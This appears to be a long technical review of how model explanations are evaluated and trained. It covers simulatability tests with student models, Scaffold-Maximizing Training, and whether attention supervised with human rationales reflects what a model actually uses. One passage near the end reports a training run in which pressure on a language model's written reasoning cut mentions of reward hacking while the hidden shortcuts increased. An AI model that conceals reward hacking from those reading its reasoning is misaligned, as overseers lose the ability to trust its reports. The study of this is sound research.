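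Several other results fit this reading. A randomly chosen sentence improved the judge's predictions of Llama-3's answers by 4.5 points, although it had no special connection to the model's answer. Single words, which reveal little of the passage, did not improve them. The reworded attributions often dropped details that a follow-up question might ask about, and most of the gain disappeared. But the most influential sentence helped far more than a random one, so the attribution method's choice of sentence mattered. Wording also seems to affect the judge, because adding the top word to the same sentence nearly halved the gain for Llama-3. With DeepSeek-R1 as the judge, the gain from the most influential sentence fell from 16.9 to 3.9 points, while step-by-step reasoning still gave a gain of 17.9 points.

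Step-by-step reasoning is the only type of explanation that helps substantially in both tests. The swaps between models suggested that it helps the judge mostly by providing information about the task. Llama-3's reasoning improved predictions of its own answers by 24.0 points and predictions of the other two models' answers by 18.2 points on average. That gap overstates how much of the benefit is specific to Llama-3, because the other two models' own reasoning improved predictions of their answers by only 20.3 points on average. Llama-3's reasoning provided about nine tenths of that improvement.

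Hong and Roth argue that the students' gains are harder to attribute to leaked answers, since the students never see the teacher's reasoning at test time. That is right, but the gains could still come from task information. A student that has practised writing out Llama-3's reasoning may simply have become better at finding answers in a passage, and Llama-3's answers are often correct. Training a student on Llama-3's answers with Mistral's reasoning would help to show whether the gains depend on Llama-3's own reasoning.

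## Optimising explanations so that students learn more

If a student's progress can rank explanations, it can also serve as a training signal for improving them. Pruthi and colleagues compared fixed attribution methods, using students that saw explanations in training but not at test time. In *Learning to Scaffold*, Fernandes, Treviso and colleagues (2022), including Pruthi, kept this setup but trained the attribution method to produce explanations that taught the student better. They call the procedure Scaffold-Maximizing Training (SMaT), after the educational term for the support a teacher adds to help a student learn.

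### Two nested loops

SMaT uses a teacher $T$, a student $S_\theta$ with parameters $\theta$, and two explainers, $E_\phi$ for the teacher and $E_\psi$ for the student. Each explainer is an attribution method that has adjustable parameters and scores the words of a text.

The inner loop trains the student on the teacher's outputs and explanations with the usual two-part loss:

$$\theta^*(\phi),\,\psi^*(\phi) = \arg\min_{\theta,\psi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{in}}}\Big[L_{\text{sim}}\big(S_\theta(x),T(x)\big) + \lambda\,L_{\text{exp}}\big(E_\psi(S_\theta,x),\,E_\phi(T,x)\big)\Big]$$

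$L_{\text{sim}}$ penalises disagreement with the teacher's output, and $L_{\text{exp}}$ is the KL divergence between the two explanations. The outer loop then adjusts the teacher's explainer so that the resulting student does better on other texts, which the student reads without explanations:

$$\phi^* = \arg\min_{\phi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{out}}}\Big[L_{\text{sim}}\big(S_{\theta^*(\phi)}(x),T(x)\big)\Big]$$

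The explainer's parameters $\phi$ affect this second loss only through what the student learned from the explanations. The outer loop uses $L_{\text{sim}}$ instead of simulation accuracy because accuracy changes in jumps and so gives no usable gradient. Neither loop changes the teacher, since the aim is to explain an existing model as it is. Some distillation methods with a similar structure do adjust the teacher to make it easier to copy.

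### One step at a time

Solving the two problems exactly would mean training a student to completion after every small change to the explainer, and then differentiating through all of that training. This is far too expensive, so Fernandes and colleagues train everything together in short rounds:

1. The student and its explainer take one gradient step on the inner loss.
2. The student takes another, provisional step on the same loss.
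3. The procedure measures the provisional student's loss on the outer texts and changes $\phi$ to reduce it. It then discards the provisional step, and the next round continues from the student of step 1.

The provisional step made training more stable. It also shows what the explainer learns. Let $g$ be the gradient of the outer loss with respect to the provisional student's parameters, and $\eta$ the student's step size. In the provisional step, $\phi$ matters only through the explanation loss, so the chain rule gives

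$$\nabla_\phi L_{\text{out}} = -\,\eta\lambda\,\nabla_\phi\big[\,g\cdot\nabla_\theta L_{\text{exp}}\,\big]$$

with $g$ held constant. Training moves $\phi$ against this gradient, which increases the product in brackets. The product is large when a change that brings the student's attention closer to the explanation also improves its predictions of the teacher on the outer texts. Suppose that imitating one attention pattern would lower the student's outer loss by 0.03, and imitating another would raise it by 0.01. The explainer shifts towards the first pattern.

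The formula contains a second derivative, which makes each round slower than ordinary training. The shortcut also optimises explanations only for their effect on the student in a single step, so it ignores longer-term effects.

### A weight for every attention head

The framework works with any explainer that has differentiable parameters. The one that Fernandes and colleagues built has very few, because it only decides how much each of the teacher's attention heads counts. For head $h$ in a text of $n$ tokens, it averages the attention logits that each token receives from all the others. It then adds up the heads using learned weights $w_h$ and applies a softmax:

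$$s^h_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} q^h_i\cdot k^h_j, \qquad E_\phi(T,x) = \mathrm{softmax}\Big(\sum_h w_h\,s^h\Big), \qquad w = \mathrm{sparsemax}(\phi)$$

Suppose a teacher with two heads is given the sentence "The star is enchanting again". The first head has average logits of 2 for "enchanting" and 0 elsewhere, and the second has 2 for "star" and 0 elsewhere. With equal weights on the heads, both words get a score of 0.32. If training moves all the weight to the first head, "enchanting" gets 0.65 and "star" gets 0.09.

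Sparsemax, like softmax, turns arbitrary numbers into weights that sum to 1. It picks the valid set of weights nearest to those numbers, which makes many of the weights exactly zero. For the inputs 1.0, 0.6 and 0.1, softmax gives 0.48, 0.32 and 0.20, whereas sparsemax gives 0.7, 0.3 and 0. A trained explainer therefore uses only some of the heads. All the weights are equal at the start of training, so SMaT begins with a plain average over every head in the model.

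The film-review teacher has 48 attention heads, so its explainer consists of 48 numbers that apply to every review. This protects SMaT against the secret codes that were a risk in Treviso and Martins' game, because it is hard to hide a code in a mixture of 48 existing attention patterns. An explainer with millions of parameters could learn one more easily, and the outer loop would favour any code that helped the student.

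### What the students gained

Fernandes and colleagues tested SMaT on film reviews from IMDb, on CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes), and on translation quality estimation, where a model reads a sentence and its machine translation and predicts the score human experts would give the translation. They compared SMaT with five fixed explainers and trained five students in each setting. The table gives the median simulation accuracy in per cent for the first two tasks. For quality estimation, it gives the median correlation between the student's scores and the teacher's.

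| Teacher's explainer | IMDb, 500 examples | IMDb, 2,000 | CIFAR-100, 2,250 | CIFAR-100, 9,000 | Quality estimation, 4,200 | Quality estimation, 8,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7 | 84.8 | 81.2 | 85.2 | 0.772 | 0.789 |
| Gradient norm | 81.7 | 84.8 | 81.0 | 85.1 | 0.854 | 0.864 |
| Gradient × input | 84.8 | 83.8 | 80.9 | 85.3 | 0.692 | 0.714 |
| Integrated gradients | 83.0 | 84.2 | 80.2 | 85.0 | 0.709 | 0.704 |
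| Attention, last layer | 80.9 | 91.5 | 82.3 | 85.3 | 0.772 | 0.780 |
| Attention, all layers | 83.0 | 90.1 | 82.5 | 85.9 | 0.819 | 0.847 |
| SMaT | 91.5 | 92.8 | 83.1 | 86.0 | 0.863 | 0.856 |

SMaT's largest gain was on IMDb with 500 reviews, where it raised simulation accuracy from 81.7 to 91.5 per cent, compared with 84.8 per cent for the best fixed explainer. With 2,000 reviews, attention from the last layer came within 1.4 points of SMaT. On CIFAR-100, SMaT beat the plain average of all heads by about half a point with 2,250 images and by almost nothing with 9,000.

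In quality estimation with 8,400 examples, the gradient norm has a higher median than SMaT, but it isn't clearly better because the interquartile ranges overlap (0.841 to 0.866 for the gradient norm, 0.851 to 0.869 for SMaT). Fernandes and colleagues attribute the higher median to chance in which language pairs the students' training samples contained. Their first preprint did not include the gradient norm. The published paper added it but kept the preprint's claim that gradient-based explainers always make students worse at quality estimation. That is true of the other two gradient methods, but the gradient norm gave better results than training without explanations at every sample size.

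The IMDb teacher classifies 91 per cent of reviews correctly, so nearly all of the ten-point gain with 500 examples could come from the student learning more quickly to recognise sentiment. The teacher's accuracy also means that the SMaT student trained on 2,000 reviews must have repeated at least about a fifth of the teacher's mistakes, though two models trained on film reviews will share some mistakes anyway.

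Quality estimation is more informative about fidelity to the teacher, because the teacher's scores have a correlation of only 0.63 with the human ones. A student that predicted the human scores perfectly would therefore have a correlation of 0.63 with the teacher. All the students did better than that, so they had learned something that the human scores alone don't contain. Any model trained on these translations may learn the same thing, though, and the experiments include no second, independent teacher to test this.

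### How even was the comparison?

The student's explainer is always based on attention, whichever method explains the teacher. For SMaT and the two fixed attention explainers, the student's attention has to match the teacher's attention. Fernandes and colleagues name only one pretrained model for each task, so the student presumably has the same architecture as the teacher, with heads that could reproduce the teacher's patterns. For the gradient methods, the student's attention has to match the teacher's gradients, which are a different kind of quantity. Training the student's own gradients to match the teacher's would have tested those methods more fairly.

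The explanation loss also has a weight of 5 for attention explainers and 0.2 for gradient explainers. Fernandes and colleagues chose the lower value because it worked better for gradients, so the choice helps the weaker methods. But students of gradient explainers therefore trained with 25 times less weight on the explanation loss.

The form of the gradient explanations may matter more. Pruthi and colleagues highlighted the top 10 per cent of words, whereas Fernandes and colleagues put the raw gradient scores straight into a softmax. If one word in a 200-word review has a score of 0.5 and all the others have 0, the softmax gives that word 0.008 and each of the others 0.005, so the target barely distinguishes it from the rest. Fernandes and colleagues suggest that this difference in form may explain why the fixed explainers did worse than in the earlier study.

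The starting point was also lower. After training on 1,000 reviews without explanations, Pruthi and colleagues' BERT-base student agreed with its teacher on 91.5 per cent of reviews. The student here, a small ELECTRA model trained with a simpler optimiser, reached 83.4 per cent with the same number. The figures are only roughly comparable because the teachers and test sets differ, but a student that starts lower has more to gain from any help.

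SMaT's advantage also depends heavily on sparsemax. Fernandes and colleagues repeated the quality-estimation experiment with 4,200 examples and other ways of normalising the head weights. Students trained without explanations scored 0.772.

| Teacher's explainer | Sparsemax | 1.5-entmax | Softmax | No normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, all layers | 0.819 | 0.715 | 0.735 | 0.778 |
| SMaT | 0.863 | 0.716 | 0.744 | 0.800 |

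With softmax, the student did worse with SMaT's explanations than with no explanations. Softmax's lack of sparsity cannot fully explain this, because 1.5-entmax also sets some weights to zero and gave the lowest scores.

In the upper row, the explainer weights all of the teacher's heads equally, and equal weights stay equal under sparsemax, entmax and softmax. The teacher's explanations were therefore the same in those three columns, yet the results range from 0.715 to 0.819. The difference presumably comes from the student's explainer, which learns weights for the student's own heads. So the way the student selects heads for comparison with the teacher's explanation can matter more than the quality of that explanation. Learning the teacher's weights as well added 0.044 with sparsemax and at most 0.009 with softmax and entmax.

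Learning the weights in the student's explainer also lets the student lower the explanation loss without changing how any of its heads work. If one head already resembles the teacher's explanation, the student can give that head all the weight.

### Which texts train the explainer?

The outer loop needs texts that the student has not trained on. In the equations of both the preprint and the published paper, these texts come from $D_{\text{test}}$, which is also the paper's symbol for the held-out set used to measure simulation accuracy. If the notation is literal, Fernandes and colleagues tuned the explainer on the texts they used for the final evaluation, and the reported scores would be too high.

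Their actual procedure may have been better than the notation suggests. For IMDb, they divided the original test set into training, development and test sets for the student. In the instructions for the released code, *learning scaffold*, the function that trains an explainer takes a training set and a validation set but no test set. This suggests that the outer loop ran on validation data, but neither the paper nor the instructions state it explicitly.

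Even if it did run on test data, 48 head weights could not memorise the teacher's answers to thousands of reviews, so using test data is unlikely to explain a ten-point gain by itself. It could more plausibly explain a half-point gain like the one on CIFAR-100.

Validation data would avoid this problem, but a SMaT student "with 500 examples" would still benefit indirectly from the extra texts on which the outer loop compares it with the teacher, while the student without explanations would not. The obvious alternative is to train the student on those texts directly, and in the IMDb results, more examples help even without explanations.

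The student and the explainer also train together, and the reported scores come from students trained this way. Fernandes and colleagues don't report how well a trained explainer teaches a new student, or one with a different architecture. Pruthi and colleagues found moderate to high agreement between the rankings of attribution methods obtained with different students. This gives some reason to expect SMaT's explanations to help other students too, but none of those methods had been adapted to a particular student.

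### Closer to human explanations

SMaT trains without human rationales, but training still brought its explanations closer to them. Fernandes and colleagues took the explainer from an IMDb run with 1,000 examples and applied it to film reviews with human highlights. They measured agreement by the area under the curve (AUC), which here is the chance that a randomly chosen highlighted word scores higher than a randomly chosen unmarked one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. SMaT reached 0.73, against 0.68 for the plain average of all heads, 0.65 for the gradient norm and 0.53 for integrated gradients. The best single head reached 0.75, but finding it required testing all 48 heads against the human highlights.

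For CIFAR-100, three volunteers ranked four unlabelled heatmaps for each picture, shown in random order, by how closely they matched the way the volunteer would explain a similar decision. On TrueSkill, a rating system designed for game players, SMaT scored 4.3, the average of all heads 0.7, integrated gradients −2.1 and gradient × input −2.7, each plus or minus about 0.7. The volunteers clearly preferred SMaT's heatmaps, but they were graduates or graduate students whom the researchers knew, and three people are too few to show how widely others would share that preference.

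The results for translation were weaker. Human annotators marked the words responsible for a bad translation. On the source sentence, SMaT had an AUC of 0.66, just below the gradient norm at 0.67. On the translation, its AUC was 0.60, compared with 0.59 for the gradient norm and 0.66 for the best head chosen with human labels.

*Selective Sparsity for Explainability with Applications to Translation Quality Estimation* (Treviso, 2023) looks more closely at which heads SMaT selects. If the heads most useful for teaching also gave the most human-like explanations, heads with larger learned weights should match the human annotations better. For the source sentence, the rank correlation between a head's weight and its match with the annotations lay between −0.10 and 0.24, depending on the language pair. SMaT had selected every head in the first layer, and leaving those out raised the correlation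 to around 0.3 for most pairs, though for English to Chinese it fell to −0.27. Treviso concludes that the learned weights can help to find plausible heads without a manual search. But a correlation of 0.3 is weak, and it appears only after excluding a whole layer that SMaT had selected.

### Why better teaching doesn't establish faithfulness

The outer loss depends only on the teacher's outputs and how well the student matches them, not on how the teacher computes its predictions. An explainer that described the teacher inaccurately would get the same reward as an accurate one if its students did equally well.

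This is a practical concern because the explainer, like a loss on attention weights, doesn't use the value vectors or output matrices, so it can't account for the effect of a head's attention. Suppose one of the teacher's heads always attends to adjectives such as "enchanting" and "dreadful", but later layers don't use its output, so switching it off would leave every prediction unchanged. SMaT could still give that head most of the weight, because a student that learns to attend to those adjectives will predict sentiment better. The explanation would then help the student but be wrong about how the teacher makes its predictions.

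It would also look convincing to people, who highlight the same adjectives. Human rationales are an extreme case. They are perfectly plausible by definition, and the students in Pruthi and colleagues' experiments learned a lot from them, although the rationales contain no information about any model. SMaT improved on both simulation accuracy and plausibility, but a focus on words that matter for the task could produce both improvements, so they are weaker evidence than two separate successes would normally be.

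The IMDb results are more direct evidence that usefulness and faithfulness are different properties. Explanations from the teacher's last-layer attention lowered simulation accuracy by 0.8 points for students with 500 reviews and raised it by 6.6 points for students with 2,000. Gradient × input did the reverse, raising accuracy by 3.1 points at 500 and lowering it by 1.0 at 2,000. The teacher and the attribution methods were the same at both sizes, so the usefulness of each method's explanations changed with the number of reviews while their faithfulness stayed the same.

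Treviso lists a theory of such tests among the field's open problems and suggests building it on a version of information theory in which the amount of information in a text depends on who uses it. In classical information theory, processing a text can never add information, but in this version it can, because processing may bring out something that a learner with limited abilities would otherwise have missed. This is a natural way to think about highlights, whose value then depends on the learner as well as on the model they explain.

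Fernandes and colleagues conclude that scaffolding is a suitable criterion for both evaluating and optimising explanations. The published version adds a warning, absent from the preprint, that "caution should be exercised when making statements about the quality of explanations" on the basis of simulability alone, especially where those statements might affect society. Fernandes and colleagues did not test whether deleting the highlighted words changes the teacher's predictions, although other researchers later measured SMaT's comprehensiveness and sufficiency. A more direct test of the explainer would be to switch off the heads that SMaT selects and compare the effect with switching off the others.

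Researchers can also include such measurements in the training objective. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) describes explainer models that learn to predict the results of experiments on another model, such as altering its internal activations or removing words from its input. An explainer trained this way is penalised for a false account of the model, even if that account would help a student. The best explainer of a model's internal features was the model itself, even when the alternatives were larger or otherwise more capable.

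## Whether supervised attention shows what the model uses

A student model can learn from human highlights and from a teacher model's attention, but this does not show how the student reaches its predictions. Attention regularisation may make a model's attention describe its computation more accurately, which would improve explanation faithfulness. It may also make the model depend more on the highlighted words, which would increase reliance. Or it may change the attention while leaving the rest of the network's computation the same. Experiments have found evidence for more than one of these outcomes, and the results depend largely on the kind of network and how researchers tested it.

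### Finding the most influential word

Some of the best evidence in favour of supervision comes from Zhong, Shao and McKeown (2019), in *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention*. They trained models to classify how one entity in a sentence regards or affects another. In "I respect my collaborator", for example, the attitude of "I" towards "my collaborator" is positive, and the human rationale is "respect". One of their two corpora, MPQA, covers positive, neutral and negative attitudes, and the other, GFBF ("good for, bad for"), covers statements that one thing helps or harms another. The network was a bidirectional LSTM with a single attention layer on top. The explanation loss was the KL divergence from the human rationale, with a $\lambda$ of 0.3.

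To test whether attention identifies the words the model uses, Zhong and colleagues replaced each word in turn with an unknown-word marker and recorded how much the model's confidence fell. They treated the word that caused the largest fall as the most influential, and used two measures of how highly attention ranked it. "Probes-needed" is the number of words a reader would have to check, from most to least attention, to reach that word. "Mass-needed" is the total attention on the words ranked above it. Lower values are better for both.

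One of their sentences is "Socialized medicine will hurt Medicare and is too expensive". Suppose that hiding "hurt" lowers the model's confidence most, and that the attention weights are 0.5 on "Medicare", 0.2 on "expensive" and 0.1 on "hurt". The reader needs three probes to reach "hurt", and the mass-needed is 0.7 (0.5 + 0.2). If "hurt" had the highest weight, the reader would need one probe and the mass-needed would be zero.

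The table gives the averages on GFBF. The last two columns cover sentences that the model classified correctly.

| Training | Probes to the rationale word | Mass to the rationale word | Probes to the most influential word | Mass to the most influential word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rationales | 8.00 | 0.80 | 8.46 | 0.78 |
| 100 rationales | 1.73 | 0.13 | 2.06 | 0.12 |
| All rationales | 1.55 | 0.11 | 2.02 | 0.10 |

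Supervision made the attention more plausible and more faithful, and training on 100 of the roughly 700 rationales produced nearly all of the improvement. The attention was slightly less faithful where the model was wrong, at 2.68 probes after training on all the rationales. Accuracy at telling "good for" from "bad for" rose from 80.4 to 88.7 per cent, compared with 85.1 per cent for a multitask model that also predicted the rationales.

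The rationale word and the most influential word both rank near the top of the trained attention, so they must often be the same word. The trained model therefore seems to rely largely on the words that people marked. It is harder to tell whether the untrained model did too, because the test doesn't compare the rationales with the influential words directly. The untrained attention fell on "Medicare" in the example sentence, but the network replaces the names of both entities with placeholders, so that position had no content of its own. The LSTM had probably already carried information there from the neighbouring word, "hurt". If so, supervision would have made the attention map more accurate without changing which word mattered. The eight-point gain in accuracy suggests that something else changed as well.

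Zhong and colleagues conclude that the untrained attention was systematically wrong because its mass-needed was 0.78, compared with 0.5 for a random baseline. But that result is compatible with attention that was merely uninformative, because 0.5 is the right baseline only if the attention is fairly even. Suppose one word in a ten-word sentence gets 0.7 of the attention and the other nine share the rest almost evenly. If each word is equally likely to be the most influential, the expected mass-needed is about 0.75.

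### Why the same method failed on MPQA

On MPQA, supervision also raised accuracy, from 62.4 to 68.7 per cent, and made the attention more convincing to people. In about 700 comparisons of the two attention maps for a sentence, crowdworkers preferred the trained attention 34.7 per cent of the time and the untrained attention 18.0 per cent, with the rest tied. But a reader who followed the trained attention would need 16.98 probes on average to find the most influential word, and the mass-needed was 0.69. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the attention was plausible but poorly faithful. They report neither probes nor mass-needed for the untrained attention on this corpus, so it isn't clear how supervision affected faithfulness.

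Zhong and colleagues suspect that the rationales were too long. Rationales average fewer than two words on GFBF and more than four on MPQA. For example, in a sentence about "China's dissatisfaction over the Taiwan issue", the annotator marked "dissatisfaction over". A model does not need "over", but the loss trains it to attend equally to both words. They therefore recommend marking only the smallest set of words that determines the label.

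Redundant words are unlikely to be the whole explanation. If the attention matched a four-word rationale that included the influential word, the reader would find that word within about four probes. The average was 17, so either the influential word often lay outside the rationale or the attention did not match the rationale on new sentences.

The neutral relations may be part of the problem. They make up more than a third of the relations in MPQA, while GFBF has no neutral class. Annotators marked words such as "consider" or "would focus on" as the reason for a neutral label, but a model can predict "neutral" by finding no positive or negative word, and then no single word supports the answer.

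### More plausible attention at no cost in accuracy

In *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation*, Nguyen, Mallart and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model can have plausible attention without classifying worse. They used a similar LSTM on hateful posts (HateXPlain), restaurant reviews (Yelp-Hat) and natural language inference (e-SNLI), and repeated each run three times. They did not test faithfulness.

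Supervising attention with human rationales made it more plausible on all three datasets. The F-score stayed about the same on the posts and the reviews but fell on e-SNLI. Nguyen and colleagues blame the fall on the annotation instructions, which led annotators to leave out words that appear in both sentences. But a model comparing the two sentences may need those words.

They also tried two forms of training without direct supervision. The first penalised attention for spreading over many words. This method was sensitive to the weight of the penalty. When the weight was too high, the attention for one pair of sentences shrank to "with" in the first and "rug" in the second. The second method replaced each human rationale with a heuristic map that kept certain parts of speech, such as nouns, verbs and adjectives. For posts and reviews, the map weighted each word by how often annotators had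 marked it across the dataset. On the restaurant reviews, attention trained on this map was more plausible than attention trained on the human rationales.

A rule that uses no information about the model can therefore produce convincing attention. With both the rule and the human rationales, stable F-scores show only that the attention loss does not harm classification. The scores could stay the same whether the model has started to use the highlighted words or has changed only its attention map.

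Nguyen and colleagues compared encoders with one, three and five LSTM layers and found that attention was less plausible in the deeper ones, meaning it matched human rationales less well, whichever kind of training they used. Deeper encoders mix more of the context into every word's vector, which seems to make the words harder for the attention layer to distinguish. They concluded that plausible attention in deep transformers "remains doubtful". Later results suggest otherwise, since a strong enough loss can make a transformer's top-layer attention very plausible, though this doesn't establish that the attention shows what the model uses to make its prediction.

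### Checking with attribution methods the loss did not use

Ferreira and colleagues tested whether the model relied on different words after training by comparing attributions from the method used in the explanation loss (guided) with attributions from other methods (non-guided). If only the guided attributions change, the model has probably satisfied the loss without coming to depend on the highlighted words.

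They trained BigBird-RoBERTa-base, a transformer that can process long texts, on 6,920 sentences from SST, a film-review dataset whose sentences average about 25 tokens. They guided top-layer attention, attention rollout or input × gradient, and averaged their main results over 15 random seeds. The rationales came from a heuristic that other researchers had designed for SST, not directly from people marking each sentence.

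The measure is AUC multiplied by 100, so random scores would get 50. Joint training minimises the sum of the two losses, and constrained training keeps the explanation loss close to its minimum. The columns show five attribution methods applied to the trained models.

| Training | Top-layer attention | Attention rollout | Input × gradient | ALTI | DecompX with classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
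| Labels only | 35.6 | 27.9 | 50.7 | 59.0 | 58.5 |
| Joint, guiding attention | 78.6 | 27.9 | 50.6 | 64.5 | 58.4 |
| Joint, guiding rollout | 37.0 | 28.7 | 50.8 | 60.2 | 58.6 |
| Joint, guiding input × gradient | 44.6 | 27.6 | 53.8 | 61.7 | 58.0 |
| Constrained, guiding attention | 87.6 | 28.2 | 51.5 | 68.3 | 57.6 |
| Constrained, guiding rollout | 63.2 | 89.1 | 67.6 | 87.9 | 76.9 |
| Constrained, guiding input × gradient | 63.9 | 42.9 | 81.5 | 74.8 | 61.3 |

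Joint training on attention raised the attention score by 43 points, but the score of DecompX with the classification head, the most complete of the five methods, went from 58.5 to 58.4. Constrained training on attention brought the attention score to 87.6, and the DecompX score was still slightly lower than in the model trained on labels alone.

ALTI is the exception. Its score rose from 59.0 to 64.5 in joint training and to 68.3 under the constraint. This is weak evidence of a change in reliance, because ALTI builds on the attention weights of every layer, including the one that the loss supervises. Ferreira and colleagues also trained some models, with three random seeds, on the explanation loss alone, so these models never learned to classify. When the loss guided attention, ALTI scored 78.2 on these models, and DecompX with the classifier scored 52.0. ALTI can evidently score high on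 a model that has no trained prediction to explain.

The AUC could stay the same even if the model had changed, for instance by switching from some unmarked words to others. Ferreira and colleagues therefore also compared the full word rankings before and after guidance. As a baseline, they used the difference between two models trained on labels alone from different random seeds. After training on attention, the rankings from the other methods mostly changed by no more than this baseline.

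### What happens below the top layer

After joint training on attention, the attributions matched the rationales better in the top layer but not in the layers below. The top layer may therefore put nearly all its attention on "enchanting" and still pass on information that the lower layers took from "star".

Ferreira and colleagues call this hacking the loss and write that the model hides its implausible computations where the attention cannot show them. The change may be simpler than they describe. A network that starts from a good language model already gathers evidence from the whole sentence in its lower layers, so the easiest way to reduce the loss is to adjust the top layer's attention and leave that process alone.

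This also helps explain why supervision worked better on GFBF. The LSTM's classifier receives only the attention-weighted sum of the word vectors, so information that the attention leaves out cannot reach it. The LSTM can still carry information from one position to another, but it has no classification token that gathers evidence separately.

The loss on attention was even easier to satisfy because Ferreira and colleagues, following Joshi and colleagues, multiplied the attention weights by 100 and passed them through another softmax before comparing them with the rationale. Consider a sentence of 25 tokens in which the rationale is a single word. If that word has an attention weight of 0.08 and each of the others has 0.038, 92 per cent of the attention is outside the rationale. But the second softmax turns the 0.08 into 0.73, so the mean absolute error is only 0.022, which is below the bound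 of 0.031 that Ferreira and colleagues set for constrained training. The AUC for this sentence would be a perfect 100, because it depends only on the ranking.

The top-layer attention may therefore have moved much less than the AUC suggests, and a small shift in attention would have little effect on other attribution methods. Ferreira and colleagues describe this transformation only for the models in which they guided attention, so it may explain part of the contrast between attention and rollout, rather than the number of layers each method covers.

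The results also don't show that supervised attention is less faithful than ordinary attention. Before supervision, the attention score was 35.6, far below DecompX at 58.5, so the two methods already ranked the words quite differently. After supervision, the attention score was far above the DecompX score. The comparison does show that the improvement in the attention map did not reflect a similar change in the model. Someone who concluded from the new map that the classifier had learned to use the right words would probably be mistaken.

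Researchers found in 2020 that training can make a model's attention look acceptable without changing the basis of its predictions. They produced the misleading attention on purpose, whereas here it is a side effect of trying to improve the model.

Something similar can happen when training acts on the reasoning that a language model writes before its answer. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). In a small run that was not part of any production model, training put direct pressure on the written reasoning. During the run, terms related to reward hacking, which means taking shortcuts to a high score, became 61 per cent less frequent, while signs of such shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. In a comparable run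 with this pressure removed, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. Written reasoning and attention weights are very different, but in both cases training improved the visible account without improving the behaviour behind it.

### Guiding the whole network

Rollout combines the attention of all the layers, so a loss on rollout should be harder to satisfy by changing only the top layers. In joint training, this loss had almost no effect, even on rollout's AUC, which went from 27.9 to 28.7. Joint training reduced the explanation loss only to 0.064, compared with 0.032 when models were trained on that loss alone.

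This is partly because $\lambda$ was chosen by classification loss. When Ferreira and colleagues raised $\lambda$ as high as 100, averaging five runs at each value, the explanation loss did approach its minimum, but the classification loss rose. It rose less when they guided attention than when they guided rollout. If matching the rationales had helped the model classify, both losses should have fallen.

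Constrained training on rollout changed the results of every attribution method. The DecompX score with the classifier rose from 58.5 to 76.9, and the input × gradient score from 50.7 to 67.6. These two scores are better evidence than ALTI's, because ALTI combines layers in much the same way as rollout. The attributions also matched the rationales better throughout the network, not only at the top. Unlike the models trained on attention, these models do appear to rely more on the words in the rationales.

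The change lowered the F1 score on the SST test set from 94.4 to 91.1. Ferreira and colleagues attribute the drop to the restriction on which words the classifier can use, but the constrained model may instead be losing the context that gives the words in the rationale their meaning. In "never enchanting", a classifier needs to combine the two words, and information normally flows from "never" into the vector at "enchanting". If the rationale contains only "enchanting", a loss on rollout penalises that flow, although a loss on top-layer attention hardly affects it.

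Constrained training on input × gradient was less reliable. Only about one run in three reduced both losses, so the researchers had to train extra models to get 15 usable ones. The results cover only the successful runs, which makes the method look more reliable than it would be in practice.

### On reviews from other sources

Advocates of explanation regularisation have often attributed better out-of-domain results to models relying more on plausible words. Ferreira and colleagues tested this on full film reviews (Movies and IMDb), business reviews (Yelp) and Amazon reviews of films and television. The table gives the mean F1 score and standard deviation across the 15 seeds.

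| Training | SST test | Movies | Yelp | IMDb | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 94.4 ± 0.5 | 91.0 ± 4.4 | 94.4 ± 1.0 | 91.2 ± 1.6 | 83.9 ± 0.9 |
| Joint, attention | 94.3 ± 0.7 | 93.1 ± 2.4 | 95.1 ± 0.4 | 91.9 ± 1.1 | 84.1 ± 0.6 |
| Joint, rollout | 94.1 ± 0.8 | 92.7 ± 2.7 | 94.8 ± 0.7 | 91.9 ± 1.0 | 84.2 ± 0.5 |
| Joint, input × gradient | 94.1 ± 0.6 | 91.1 ± 3.4 | 94.7 ± 0.5 | 91.3 ± 1.4 | 84.3 ± 0.9 |
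| Constrained, attention | 94.5 ± 0.5 | 90.6 ± 4.8 | 94.5 ± 1.3 | 90.7 ± 2.2 | 83.4 ± 1.1 |
| Constrained, rollout | 91.1 ± 0.8 | 89.6 ± 2.7 | 92.4 ± 0.8 | 89.2 ± 0.9 | 81.4 ± 0.8 |
| Constrained, input × gradient | 91.6 ± 1.5 | 75.8 ± 15.1 | 89.0 ± 6.2 | 83.4 ± 7.6 | 80.0 ± 2.6 |

Joint training on attention gave a higher average than training on labels alone on all four outside datasets. The gains are modest, at about 1.6 standard errors on Movies and 2.4 on Yelp. The smaller standard deviations suggest that much of the gain comes from fewer bad runs rather than better results in a typical run.

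Greater reliance on plausible words does not explain these gains well. Joint training on rollout improved the Movies score by 1.7 points, almost as much as joint training on attention did, even though it left the results of every attribution method nearly unchanged. Constrained training on attention matched the rationales more closely than joint training did, but its Movies score was 2.5 points lower. A summary in the paper marks constrained attention as an out-of-domain improvement, but its average is below that of training on labels alone on three of the four datasets. The models that showed the clearest signs of relying on plausible words did worse everywhere.

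Ferreira and colleagues also compared individual runs and found that models whose attributions matched human rationales more closely did not score better out of domain, whether the match was measured on SST or on the outside reviews. The F1 score on SST didn't predict out-of-domain scores either. A developer who has only in-domain data therefore cannot use the match with human rationales to pick the runs that will generalise well.

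With the constraint on rollout, the score fell by 3.3 points on SST, the kind of text the model had trained on, and by 1.5 to 2.5 points on the other datasets. Because the drop was largest on SST, these results don't establish that relying on plausible words harms generalisation.

The evidence that the constrained models relied on plausible words is also weaker outside SST. On 50 Yelp reviews that Ferreira and colleagues annotated with the help of a language model, constraining rollout raised the DecompX score from 59.5 to 65.5, about a third of the rise on SST. The Movies reviews average 786 tokens, roughly thirty times the length of the training sentences, and are too long for DecompX. On these, the input × gradient score rose only from 58.1 to 59.3. The models seem to have transferred only part of what they learned about using rationale words in single sentences.

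### How far the result extends

Ferreira and colleagues studied one task and one pretrained model. They think other tasks are unlikely to behave differently, because the weakness lies in the method itself. The results on GFBF are a reason for caution, because supervised attention did identify the influential words there. That experiment used a different kind of network and much shorter rationales, so it doesn't contradict the findings on transformers, but it does show that attention supervision doesn't always fail.

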